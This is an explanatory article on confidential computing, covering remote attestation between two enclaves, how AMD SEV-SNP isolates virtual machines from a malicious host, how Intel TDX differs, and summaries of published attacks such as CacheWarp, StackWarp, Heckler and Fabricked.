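# Remote attestation between two trusted execution environments

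## What is an enclave, and what can it prove to a stranger?

Confidential computing is a set of processor technologies that protect data while a program is working on it. Disk encryption already protects files in storage, and protocols such as TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, protect data on the network. But an ordinary processor works on unencrypted data in memory, and whoever runs the machine can read that memory. On a rented cloud server, an administrator at the provider can dump the memory of a customer's virtual machine and search it for passwords, medical records or the weights of a language model.

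A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the processor protects from the machine's owner, its operating system and its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. An enclave is a single running TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment where outsiders cannot read or change the data in use, or change the code.

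That definition does not include secrecy of the code. Some TEEs offer it, but the usual ones cannot offer it at the start. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, this is because the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from, and the untrusted machine copies that program into memory. Anything secret, including model weights, therefore has to be sent after the enclave is running, and its owner will want proof of what is running before sending it. Remote attestation provides that proof in the form of a signed statement, rooted in the chip, of which program started there.

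### What the host can do, and what the model leaves out

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a program on an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the provider's boot firmware, hypervisor and host operating system, as well as the customer's own software. An enclave reduces the TCB to the processor, its firmware and whatever runs inside the enclave. Everything else on the machine, together with the people who operate it, is called the host, and the enclave's protection does not depend on the host behaving correctly.

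The host still has a lot of power. The adversary in MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft released for public review, has full control of the hypervisor, the host operating system, the network and the disks. It can start and stop virtual machines, read any memory outside the enclave and tamper with the queues through which a virtual machine exchanges data with its devices. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, is part of the Linux kernel's documentation and adds some less obvious powers. The host loads the guest's firmware and kernel, and it can give a running guest a false time or poor randomness. Reshetova and Bilbao also point out that none of this assumes a malicious provider. A hypervisor is a lot of code, so removing it from the TCB is useful even when everyone who runs it is honest.

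Current TEEs do not guarantee availability, and none can stop the host from switching an enclave off, starving it of processor time or dropping its network traffic. In *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a set of slides from the chip maker AMD, Powell (2022) trusts the cloud provider to press the "run button" but not with confidentiality or integrity. *Attestations*, by de Dinechin, Bottomley and colleagues, explains that the host manages the physical resources and may have to withdraw them for anything from cost control to a flooded data centre. When one enclave stops hearing from another, it therefore cannot tell whether its peer has crashed or the peer's host has cut the connection. MITRE's remedy is a heartbeat, under which a checking party withdraws its trust if it hears nothing for a set time.

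Side channels let the host infer secrets from timing or memory-access patterns instead of reading them directly. The consortium's threat definition assumes that no exploitable side channels exist. When researchers released a toolkit for tracing them on AMD's servers, AMD replied in its *SNPeek* bulletin that the techniques were already known and fell outside its published threat model, though it also pointed to new processor features that address some of them.

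The industry's common definition covers more physical attacks than vendors promise to protect against. The consortium counts "basic" physical attacks as in scope, including monitoring a memory bus and plugging a hostile device into a port, and excludes only long, invasive attacks on the chip itself. Slides that Singh presented for AMD in 2021 offer protection against "offline" attacks, such as reading memory modules after a shutdown. When researchers intercepted the memory bus of a running server, AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that Intel took the same position on its own products.

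The vendors' position is the one to plan around, since only they could ship a fix. ANSSI concludes from it that a customer who fears a targeted attack by the provider should change provider or buy hardware and keep it locked up, and should treat confidential computing as an extra layer of defence. This fits poorly with how vendors sell the technology, as a way to avoid trusting the provider at all.

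### Protected processes and protected virtual machines

Enclaves come in two sizes. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, protect part of a single process. The programmer splits an application into a trusted part, which lives in encrypted memory, and an untrusted part, which deals with the operating system on its behalf. The trusted part contains little code, so a reviewer can hope to read it. But few applications split neatly, and developers soon built frameworks that load a whole program into the enclave together with a substitute for the operating system, which loses much of the benefit of a small trusted computing base (TCB). SGX is also poorly suited to work that needs a lot of memory and, as ANSSI notes, lacks support for specialised hardware such as GPUs.

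A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) all work this way. Each machine has its own memory-encryption key, and existing software runs inside without changes. The drawback is a larger TCB, because it includes a complete operating system kernel. Kernel developers have traditionally assumed that the hardware is trustworthy, but a kernel inside a confidential VM has to treat its disk, its network card and even its interrupts as possible means of attack. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, say the industry shifted from protecting processes to protecting whole machines around 2019. The confidential VM is the natural choice for a large language model, which uses a lot of memory and needs GPUs.

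### The cryptography of a proof

Attestation needs only four standard tools, and a reader who has them can follow everything else.

A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of SHA-256, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A measurement is a hash of what the host loaded into an enclave. Since software starts in stages, systems often fold the hashes of the stages together:

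new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Change one byte of any component, or load the components in a different order, and the final value comes out different. So a single value can stand for a long sequence. de Dinechin and colleagues trace the method back to the Trusted Platform Module, a small tamper-resistant chip from around 2000 that had no room to store a full log.

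A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Here the signing key belongs to the chip, and neither the host nor the enclave's own software can access it.

A stranger can use a certificate chain to check whose key signed an attestation report. A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key. The stranger starts with a key they already accept, the chip vendor's root key. On AMD's servers, the root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key specific to one chip and its firmware versions. That last key signs the report.

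A nonce is an unpredictable number used once. The checking party sends it and the chip signs it along with the measurement, so nobody can have recorded the answer in advance. A signed timestamp would do the same job if the enclave had a trustworthy clock, but in many TEEs the only clock belongs to the host. Fresh signatures are quick to produce. Thijsman and colleagues measured about 4.4 milliseconds for an SEV-SNP report, although the machine handled requests one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests took about 44 milliseconds. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the chip may have computed the measurement weeks before, when the enclave started.

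### Who presents, who checks and who decides

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published as RFC 9334. It defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence, a signed statement about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence by checking it against certificates, reference values (the measurements it expects to see) and a policy, then issues an attestation result. The relying party reads the result and decides what to do, for example whether to release a decryption key. Two other roles supply the verifier with information. An endorser, normally the chip manufacturer, vouches for the signing key, and a reference value provider specifies which measurements are good. One computer can play several roles at once.

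Evidence can reach a verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier without interpreting it and receives the result. In the passport model, the attester goes to the verifier first, collects a signed result and shows it to as many relying parties as it likes. This saves work, and relying parties need to understand only one result format however many kinds of chip exist, but the result can become outdated. De Dinechin and colleagues prefer the background-check model for confidential computing because it lets the owner of a secret revoke access at any time.

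Either route can involve a third party that could lie. MITRE's list of adversaries includes a verification service, run by a cloud provider or chip vendor, that accepts evidence it should reject because an attacker has compromised it or a government has coerced it. A relying party can avoid this problem by doing the verifier's job itself, on the same machine, which Birkholz and colleagues treat as a variation on the background check. The relying party must then hold its own certificates, reference values and policy, and keep them current.

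### Two enclaves that have never met

Suppose enclave A runs a company's language model and enclave B holds an organisation's private records. The organisation wants the model to answer questions about the records. The company does not want its weights to leak, the organisation does not want anyone to read its records, and neither trusts the host of either enclave.

RFC 9334's use cases for attestation include a model owner that releases a model only to an attested device and a holder of health data that does the same with its data. Usually one end is a server that its owner already trusts, so only the other end has to be checked. When both ends are enclaves on untrusted machines, they need mutual attestation, in which each appraises the other and acts in turn as attester, verifier and relying party. One enclave must present its evidence first. The RFC notes that evidence can be sensitive,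 since it may identify a device or reveal outdated firmware to an attacker, and that a two-way exchange can typically begin only if one side's evidence is safe to show to a stranger.

Some designs avoid a link between enclaves. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data, but Thijsman and colleagues say it is several orders of magnitude slower than normal execution. Their own design puts both parties' code and data in one confidential VM, with a software sandbox around each component and a manifest of permitted data flows that the parties agree on beforehand. This removes the network connection, but both parties must then rely on the same host and sandbox. With two enclaves, each party runs its own software on a machine it chooses, but security also depends on the connection between them.

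Before either enclave sends anything worth stealing, its code must establish four things about the other:

1. The peer's chip is genuine. The signature on the evidence leads back to the vendor's root key, the memory protection is on, and the firmware is not a version with known holes. Without this check, an ordinary computer could sign whatever it liked with a key of its own making.
2. The peer's code is the expected code. The measurement matches a reference value. A valid signature alone, ANSSI warns, shows only that a TEE somewhere produced a report.
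3. The evidence is fresh. The signed data contains the nonce that the checking enclave has just sent. Otherwise a host could replay an old report from a machine that it has since compromised.
4. The connection ends inside that same enclave. Otherwise a host could pass along perfectly good evidence from a real enclave while holding the other end of the encrypted line itself.

People tend to forget the fourth. The evidence describes an enclave, the connection leads to whoever holds a certain key, and nothing joins the two unless the designer joins them. On SEV-SNP the join goes through REPORT_DATA, a field of 64 bytes that the guest fills in and the chip signs without interpreting. Powell describes the basic move: the guest generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the field. The prototype by Thijsman and colleagues uses all the space, with 32 bytes for a hash of the nonce and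 32 for a hash of the public key:

report = Sign(chip key; measurement, H(nonce) ‖ H(public key))

One signature then covers the code, the moment and the key. If the connection depends on the matching private key, and that key never leaves the enclave, the host cannot impersonate the enclave. This dependence is hard to get right in a real protocol. MITRE notes that formal analysis has found some designs that attest during the TLS handshake to be open to relay attacks, in which a party accepts genuine evidence from a machine other than its peer.

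### Identity, not good behaviour

If all four checks pass, enclave B has good evidence that it is communicating with a particular program on a genuine chip, but no evidence that the program is secure. MITRE points out that a buffer overflow in the code is still there after attestation, and that an attacker who flips an administrator flag in valid memory need not run any new code that a monitor could notice. ANSSI makes the same point about weak passwords and database queries that accept hostile input.

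A program can also do harm without a bug. Thijsman and colleagues concede that, in their design, a component with legitimate permission to produce output could encode other people's secrets in that output. The server code that runs the language model in enclave A might copy every record it reads into a log for the company. The code's measurement would still match the reference value, because the logging is part of the code the company published. The organisation behind enclave B can catch this only if somebody it trusts has read the source and can link that source to the hash.

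## How does AMD SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine from its host?

Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) is AMD's technology for running confidential VMs on its EPYC server processors. AMD developed it in three generations, the second and third each closing a gap left by the one before. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer the third generation, SEV-SNP, in their clouds, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

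### Three generations

SEV, which AMD introduced in 2016, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so a hypervisor that reads the memory sees only encrypted bytes. But whenever a virtual machine pauses, the processor saves the machine's registers, which hold the values a program is currently using. SEV left these saved registers exposed to the hypervisor, and they could contain a password or an encryption key.

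SEV-ES (Encrypted State) followed in 2017 and encrypts a guest's registers every time the guest pauses. When a guest executes an instruction that needs the hypervisor's help, the hypervisor normally reads the registers to see what the guest is requesting. Under SEV-ES, the processor instead raises an exception inside the guest, and the guest's kernel decides which values to pass to the hypervisor.

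Under SEV and SEV-ES, the hypervisor could still tamper with guest memory that it could not read. In its white paper on SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), AMD (2020) writes that those earlier versions were designed for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that may have bugs but does not set out to attack its guests. SEV-SNP is designed for a malicious hypervisor that may conspire with devices and other virtual machines. SEV-SNP first appeared in the EPYC 7003 processors in 2021. AMD warns that the white paper describes design goals, which the finished products may not fully meet.

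Tampering is useful to an attacker even without the key. Suppose an enclave removes a user from its list of authorised people, and the host then puts back the encrypted page from an hour earlier. The user is on the list again, and the enclave's software has no reason to suspect anything. AMD distinguishes four attacks of this kind:

| Attack | What the host does | What SEV-SNP enforces |
| --- | --- | --- |
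| Replay | Puts back an old copy of a page | Only a page's owner can write to it |
| Corruption | Overwrites a page with junk | Only a page's owner can write to it |
| Aliasing | Makes two guest pages share one physical page | A physical page belongs to one guest page at a time |
| Remapping | Moves a guest page to a different physical page | A guest page has one physical page at a time |

Together, these rules provide SEV-SNP's central guarantee that if a virtual machine can read a private page, "it must always read the value it last wrote". Otherwise, the read must fail with an error.

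### The secure processor and its keys

The main processor cores run the hypervisor's code, so a separate microcontroller on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages the keys. It has its own memory, fuses and cryptographic hardware, and it runs firmware that AMD signs.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how the hypervisor and the secure processor work together. To create a confidential VM, the hypervisor gives the firmware a page of memory, where the firmware stores an encrypted record of the information it needs about the VM, including its memory key. The hypervisor can no longer write to that page or decrypt its contents. The hypervisor then chooses a number for the VM, called an address space identifier (ASID), and the firmware installs the key in the slot for that number. From then on, the processor tags each of the VM's memory accesses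 with the ASID, and the memory controller encrypts and decrypts the data with the matching key, which software on the main cores never handles.

The number of key slots limits how many confidential VMs can run at once. AMD lists 15 keys for its first EPYC generation, 509 for the second, and 1,006 for the EPYC 8004 and 9004 processors.

Encryption protects a guest's data only once it leaves the chip. In the processor's caches, the data is unencrypted, and ASID tags keep it separate from other guests' data. A new guest that reused a previous guest's ASID would share cache lines with that guest, so the firmware will not activate the new guest until the hypervisor has flushed the caches and write buffers.

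The owner of a confidential VM also supplies a guest policy, a set of switches that the firmware enforces and that nobody can change while the VM exists. One switch permits debugging, which lets the host read the VM's secrets through a firmware command that decrypts guest memory. Anyone deciding whether to trust the VM therefore has to check its policy as well as its code. Another switch permits a migration agent, a helper VM that can move the confidential VM's state to a different server. The agent is then part of the confidential VM's TCB, because it receives everything needed to rebuild that VM elsewhere.

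### Memory encryption and the physical address

The memory controller encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes using AES, the standard encryption algorithm. If it used only the key, equal blocks would look equal wherever they lay in memory, and the host could search for repeated data. So the controller also mixes in a tweak, a value computed from the block's physical address. Older EPYC processors do this with 128-bit keys in a mode known as XEX, and from the EPYC 8004 and 9004 generation AMD added 256-bit keys in a closely related mode, XTS. Both have this form:

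ciphertext = E(K, plaintext ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here E is AES encryption, K is the virtual machine's key, a is the physical address of the block, T(a) is the tweak and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or. The same plaintext encrypts to different ciphertexts at different addresses because T(a) differs.

But the key stays the same while the machine runs, and each block's address is fixed, so the same plaintext at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Network protocols avoid this by mixing a counter into every message. A memory controller could do the same, but it would need to store a counter for every block and protect the counters from tampering. Intel's first SGX processors did this, and they set aside only about 128 MB of memory for all enclaves together. AMD left the counters out, which lets it encrypt all of a server's memory.

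Repeated ciphertext leaks information to anyone who can see it. If enclave B keeps a yes-or-no flag in an otherwise unchanging block, the host sees two ciphertexts alternate at that address and can tell each time the flag changes. If the host learns the flag's value once, it can read the flag from then on. AMD's original SEV-SNP design lets the hypervisor read the encrypted bytes. Processors from the EPYC 8005 generation add ciphertext hiding, which stops host software from seeing those bytes, and a guest's owner can require this feature through the guest policy. Ciphertext hiding does not hide the bytes from someone who taps the wires between processor and memory.

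Determinism also allows replay, because an old ciphertext put back at its old address decrypts to the old data. The encryption includes no checksum, so if someone overwrites a block with junk, the guest reads random values without warning. SEV-SNP addresses both problems by controlling who may write to memory, without changing the encryption.

### One memory access, step by step

SEV-SNP controls memory access through the reverse map table (RMP), a single machine-wide table with one entry for each 4 KB page of memory that virtual machines may use. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table takes up 4 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory. An entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, the secure processor or a particular guest. For a guest's page, it also records the address at which the guest should find it.

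A virtual machine needs two translations to reach its memory, and the table comes into use after both. When a program in enclave A reads a private page:

1. The enclave's own page tables translate the program's virtual address into a guest physical address, the address that the enclave's kernel takes for real memory.
2. A further set of tables, the nested page tables, translates the guest physical address into a system physical address, the actual location in the server's memory. The hypervisor writes these tables, so the result may be a lie.
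3. The processor looks up the RMP entry for that location. It checks that the page belongs to enclave A, that the guest address in the entry matches the one from step 1, and that the entry's validated bit is set.
4. If everything matches, the processor completes the read and remembers the result, so that it need not repeat the lookup each time. Otherwise it blocks the read and raises an exception.

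The RMP is called a "reverse map" because the guest address it records for a physical page reverses the mapping in the nested page tables, which translate guest addresses to physical ones.

The processor applies the ownership rule to every write, including those by the hypervisor and other virtual machines. Devices such as network cards reach memory through a separate translation unit, where the hardware also checks the RMP. The hardware does not check the hypervisor's reads, because AMD relies on encryption to keep them harmless. The RMP is stored in ordinary memory, and during setup the firmware confirms that it is large enough to cover its own pages, so software cannot simply overwrite it. This does not protect the table from someone who tampers with the memory modules.

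The hypervisor still allocates memory, using the RMPUPDATE instruction to assign a page to a guest at a given guest address. Each time it does, the processor clears the page's validated bit, and the guest cannot use the page as private memory until it accepts the page by setting the bit with another instruction, PVALIDATE. Only a guest can execute PVALIDATE, and only for its own memory, so the hypervisor cannot set the bit on its own. The secure processor can also produce validated pages, which is how an enclave gets its initial pages.

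### The host tries to swap two of enclave A's pages

Suppose enclave A keeps the list of people who may query the company's model at guest address G1, and text that users have typed at guest address G2. The list lies in physical page P1 and the text in physical page P2. If the host could make the pages trade places, the enclave would read a stranger's text as its access list. Enclave A has validated both pages, so the RMP holds these entries:

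| Physical page | Owner | Expected guest address | Validated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | Enclave A | G1 | Yes |
| P2 | Enclave A | G2 | Yes |

The host edits the nested page tables so that G1 maps to P2 and G2 maps to P1. This attack succeeds on a machine with only SEV or SEV-ES. The encrypted bytes stay at the same physical addresses, so the tweaks still match and the bytes decrypt correctly.

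With SEV-SNP, when enclave A reads guest address G1, the host's altered mapping directs the read to physical page P2. Enclave A owns P2 and the page's validated bit is set, but P2's entry in the reverse map table lists guest address G2, not G1. The processor therefore blocks the read, and enclave A cannot continue until the host restores the mapping.

The host might next use RMPUPDATE to change the entries, so that P2's entry lists G1 and P1's lists G2. The processor allows this and clears both validated bits. When enclave A reads G1, the owner and address now match, but the read fails because the validated bit is clear. The processor raises an exception inside the enclave. Because the enclave's kernel had already validated G1, it can detect that the host has interfered and shut down.

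The host also cannot copy the encrypted bytes from one page to the other, because it does not own the pages and the processor blocks the write. The host could take ownership back first, but then the pages would return to enclave A unvalidated. The copied bytes would also decrypt to noise, because the encryption tweak depends on the physical address.

The protection fails if the enclave's kernel responds to the exception by validating G1 again. Two physical pages would then both be valid for G1, and the host could switch between them at will, showing the enclave either old or new data. The processor does not prevent this, so AMD requires the guest never to validate the same address twice. AMD suggests that the guest either validate all memory at startup and refuse any more, or keep a record of what it has already validated. The guarantee that a guest always reads what it last wrote therefore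 depends partly on the guest's kernel, which is chosen by the enclave's owner rather than the host.

The host can still move pages, for example to free up memory, but only through the secure processor. Before the hypervisor writes a guest page to disk, the secure processor's firmware encrypts the page under a separate key, computes an authentication tag, and stores the tag and the page's guest address where the hypervisor cannot change them. When the hypervisor loads the page back, the firmware checks that the contents are unchanged and returns the page to the same guest address.

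These checks cause a fairly small slowdown. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports about 4 percent on a standard set of integer benchmarks and about 2 percent on server-side Java, using AMD's figures for the EPYC 7003 processors. Ordinary virtual machines on the same server also slow down, because the processor checks their writes too. AMD (2026) has published an extension, RMPOPT, to reduce that slowdown.

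### Privilege levels inside the enclave

Besides separating the enclave from the host, SEV-SNP can divide the enclave internally into up to four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), from VMPL0, the most privileged, to VMPL3, the least. The RMP entry for each private page then holds each level's permissions for reading, writing and two kinds of execution. When a guest validates a page, VMPL0 gets full access and the other levels get none. A level can grant a less privileged level only permissions that it has itself.

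These privilege levels let a small program guard a larger one. The guard runs at VMPL0 and the operating system at a less privileged level, so even an attacker who takes over the kernel cannot reach the guard's memory. AMD specifies an interface for such a guard, the Secure VM Service Module, and updated it in *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026). COCONUT, an open-source implementation written in Rust, runs at VMPL0 with Linux at VMPL1. One use is a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which does the job of a TPM chip in software. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor provides the virtual TPM, so it offers no protection against a malicious host.

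VMPL0 can also run a paravisor, a layer that handles SEV-SNP's special requirements for an operating system with little support for them. Microsoft uses its own paravisor on Azure, which lets customers move existing Windows and Linux machines with few changes. Because the cloud provider's code then runs at the most privileged level of the customer's enclave, the customer has to trust the provider's programmers, although the hardware still keeps its administrators out.

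### Shared pages

The guest has to share some memory pages to exchange data with the outside world, because neither the hypervisor nor an ordinary device can use its private memory. It marks each page using the C-bit in its own page tables, where 1 means private and encrypted with the guest's key, and 0 means shared. Because the guest controls this bit, the host cannot turn a private page into a shared one. The RMP's guarantees do not apply to shared pages, and the host can read or change them at any time.

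All network and disk traffic normally passes through memory pages shared with the host. To send a message, the enclave copies it from private to shared memory and tells the device to fetch it there. The enclave has to encrypt the message before copying it, which is why AMD recommends encrypted protocols for network traffic and full-disk encryption for storage. All traffic between enclaves A and B crosses shared pages on both hosts, so each enclave has to do its own encryption and decryption inside private memory.

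The extra copy slows programs that move a lot of data. SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O), which AMD lists as new in the EPYC 9005 processors, lets a guest check a device's identity and then allow it to access private memory directly. The device must support the matching industry standard. Direct access matters most for GPUs, which exchange large amounts of data with the guest.

### What the host keeps

The hypervisor still decides when each enclave runs, on which cores and with how much memory. It also delivers interrupts, the signals that tell an operating system about events such as an arriving network packet. A malicious hypervisor can send interrupts at moments when real hardware would not, for example while the enclave's kernel has switched them off to finish a delicate operation. It could also report an illegal instruction after a simple addition. An enclave can opt into a mode called Restricted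 Injection, in which the hypervisor may send only one kind of signal, called a doorbell. The enclave then looks up what happened and handles it when it is ready.

The hypervisor can also mislead a guest about the hardware. A guest learns which features the processor has by running the CPUID instruction, and the hypervisor usually supplies the result. In AMD's example, the hypervisor understates how much space the processor needs to save its registers, so the guest reserves too little memory and the next save overwrites whatever lies beyond it. With SEV-SNP, the secure processor can check these results before the guest relies on them.

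Several of these defences are optional, as is protection against a host that manipulates the branch predictor, the processor circuit that guesses which code will run next. A guest can also refuse to run on a server with simultaneous multithreading, where two threads share one core. So knowing that a machine runs SEV-SNP is not enough to tell how well it resists an active attack by its host.

The host can observe how an enclave behaves under every setting in the 2020 design. It controls the nested page tables, so it can make pages temporarily unavailable and see which ones the enclave tries to access. It can also read performance counters, observe which parts of a shared cache the enclave uses, and see the timing, size and destination of all network traffic. AMD's threat model lists cache side channels, page-level tracking and performance-counter tracking as unmitigated in all three generations.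 AMD argues that page accesses and counters typically reveal only which program is running, while the sensitive part is the data.

That argument is weak for an enclave like B. If each person's records sit on different pages, the host can tell from the pages a query touches whose records somebody looked up, even though it never reads the records. AMD tells owners to choose cryptographic libraries whose access patterns do not depend on secrets, but ordinary databases rarely meet that standard. Newer chips address some of these weaknesses. AMD lists virtualised performance counters for the EPYC 8005 processors and, in a single line, mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks on the EPYC 9006.

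### How Intel TDX differs

Intel's TDX defends against much the same host, but it protects page mappings with software, while AMD's hardware checks each translation. The TDX module, a program that Intel signs, runs on the main cores in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. It keeps the page tables for an enclave's private memory, and the hypervisor can change them only through the module. An attempt to swap two of enclave A's pages would fail earlier than on AMD, because the host could not write the false mapping. The guest still has to accept each new page, as with PVALIDATE. TDX also encrypts memory with a separate key for each virtual machine and a tweak based on the address. As on AMD, equal data at the same address gives equal ciphertext, but host software that reads a private page gets zeros instead of the encrypted bytes. Some Intel processors can also add a checksum to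 memory to detect many kinds of corruption when they next read the data, which AMD's design cannot do. Under both systems, the host still controls scheduling, devices and shared pages, and can observe much of the enclave's behaviour. TDX users have to trust Intel's module as well as its chip, much as SEV-SNP users have to trust the firmware on AMD's secure processor.

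## What can malicious software on the host still do?

Researchers have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP without opening a server. All their attacks need control of the host's system software, usually the hypervisor, and some also need control of the boot firmware, which starts the server and configures its components. A cloud provider controls both. AMD treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is meant to resist these attacks, except for the side channels that AMD excludes from its threat model.

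Readers can tell which servers each flaw affects from the number of AMD's processor design. Zen 3, in the EPYC 7003 series, was the first design with SEV-SNP. Zen 4 followed in the 8004 and 9004 series, and Zen 5 in the 9005 series.

### Watching encrypted memory change

Because SEV-SNP's memory encryption is deterministic, a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a value changes and when an old one comes back. Researchers call this a ciphertext side channel.

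Neural networks are exposed to it because they repeat the same operations for every input, and the intermediate values they write to memory depend on their weights. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports that HyperTheft, published in 2024, recovered a network's weights this way, and that a related attack called CipherSteal recovered users' inputs. In the example of enclaves A and B, HyperTheft could expose the company's model, and CipherSteal could expose the organisation's records. Both attacks work by observing the main processor's memory, so they matter most for models that run there instead of on a GPU.

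The address-based tweak encrypts a value differently at every address, which should limit the damage. However, the secure processor will move a guest's page at the hypervisor's request and re-encrypt the data for the new location. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used this service to test guesses about the guest's data, leaking kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords, and taking over a user's web session.

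AMD's countermeasure is ciphertext hiding, which arrived only with Zen 5. Owners of confidential VMs on Zen 3 and Zen 4 have to rely on careful programming. AMD advises keeping secrets from affecting a program's timing and memory accesses. This helps against other side channels but does not fully protect against this one, because a program that follows the advice still produces the same ciphertext each time it writes the same secret to the same memory location.

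Ciphertext hiding also leaves other channels open. One recent attack, PowerHooK, extracts bytes of an encryption key from the processor's power readings. AMD responded that the technique relies on an interface for reading power use, and pointed to a supported SEV-SNP configuration to address it. Another attack, GhostFetch, uses the prefetcher, the circuit that loads data before a program requests it. In *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack*, AMD accepts that confidentiality can fail if the victim's branches or memory accesses depend on a secret, but disputes that the researchers found a new prefetcher.

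Skyfall, an attack that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, reads data inside the chip, where SEV-SNP does not encrypt it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), when the hypervisor makes a confidential VM fail to start, the processor skips its usual cleanup and leaves part of the VM's saved state in its cache. The hypervisor can then read this data through Transient Scheduler Attacks, a family of timing flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. The attack exploits gaps in AMD's existing fixes for these flaws, according to *SKYFALL*.

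The team recovered saved registers and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To make the key easier to catch, they had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in a register. They say a real attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a tool that runs a VM one instruction at a time. AMD dates its microcode fix 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November.

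### Writes that disappear

A processor core keeps recent writes in its cache and copies them to memory later. SEV-SNP's central guarantee is that a guest always reads the value it last wrote, and this depends on the core eventually making that copy. In the CacheWarp attack, disclosed in November 2023 by researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, the hypervisor prevented the copy by using an old processor instruction that empties the cache without saving its contents. The guest lost its latest writes and went on working with the previous values.

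The reverse map table (RMP) does not stop the host from discarding a guest's write, because the host never writes to the guest's page. Suppose enclave B marks a user as logged out and the host discards that write. Enclave B still treats the user as logged in, even though its code is correct and its memory is encrypted. CacheWarp used discarded writes to log in to a VM without a password and gain administrator rights inside it. AMD released a microcode fix for Zen 3 in the month the attack was disclosed. Zen 1 and Zen 2 got no fix because they offer only SEV and SEV-ES, which never protected memory integrity.

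StackWarp, a later attack from the same centre, tampers with the stack pointer, the register that marks where a program keeps its return addresses and local variables. It affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, according to CISPA. The attackers recovered an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature, The Hacker News (2026) reports, and bypassed password checks in OpenSSH, the standard remote-login program, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. AMD released microcode in July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026, and planned to patch some embedded processors in April.

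The StackWarp attack depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT). In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude that leaving SMT on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. Forbidding SMT through the guest policy was a useful precaution even before the attack was published, though it reduces computing capacity somewhat.

### Interrupts that no device sent

Kernel developers wrote many interrupt handlers, the routines that respond to interrupts, on the assumption that the interrupts were real. A hypervisor that delivers a guest's interrupts can choose their type and timing. In Heckler (2024), researchers at ETH Zurich injected interrupts whose handlers change register values that the interrupted program is about to use. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that this altered data and control flow in confidential VMs, and that the attack targeted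 both Intel TDX and SEV-SNP. The researchers bypassed the password checks of OpenSSH and sudo.

The same group's WeSee attack abused the exception that SEV-ES introduced to let a guest choose which registers to share with the hypervisor. The hypervisor raised that exception when the guest had made no request, and the guest's handler still exchanged data with it.

Linux 6.6.7, released in December 2023, closed Heckler's main route by changing how a confidential guest handles an old type of system call. Unlike the fixes for CacheWarp and StackWarp, this one is in the guest's kernel, so the enclave's owner can install it without the host's help. It also changes the enclave's measurement if the chip measures the kernel.

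### Misleading the secure processor

Attacks that use side channels or injected interrupts depend on what the victim's software does, but flaws in AMD's microcode, firmware or chip configuration can expose any confidential VM on the machine.

Microcode is low-level code inside the processor that determines how it carries out instructions. An AMD processor is meant to accept only microcode updates that AMD has signed. CVE-2024-56161, which AMD disclosed in February 2025, was a flaw in the signature check. The check used an unsuitable hash function, so someone with administrator access to the host could create an update that passed. Google researchers found the flaw and demonstrated it on Zen 1 to Zen 4 with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. If an enclave based its keys on such numbers, the host could guess the keys. AMD's fix combined new microcode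 with new firmware for the secure processor, so that a remote party could check for the fix through attestation.

Later attacks left AMD's code intact but interfered with its view of memory. The secure processor sets up the RMP when a server turns on SEV-SNP. If the table starts out correct, the hypervisor can do little harm after that. *RMPocalypse* (2025) found insufficient protection during this setup on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. The attacks that followed used the Infinity Fabric, the on-chip network that connects the cores, the secure processor, memory and devices. Its configuration determines whether data sent to a given address goes to memory or to a device.

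In Fabricked, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde modified the boot firmware so that the fabric's configuration stayed unlocked, and diverted the secure processor's writes while it was setting up the RMP. The setup appeared to succeed, but the table in memory was still as the hypervisor had left it. The hypervisor could therefore edit the RMP, including the entries that protect the table itself.

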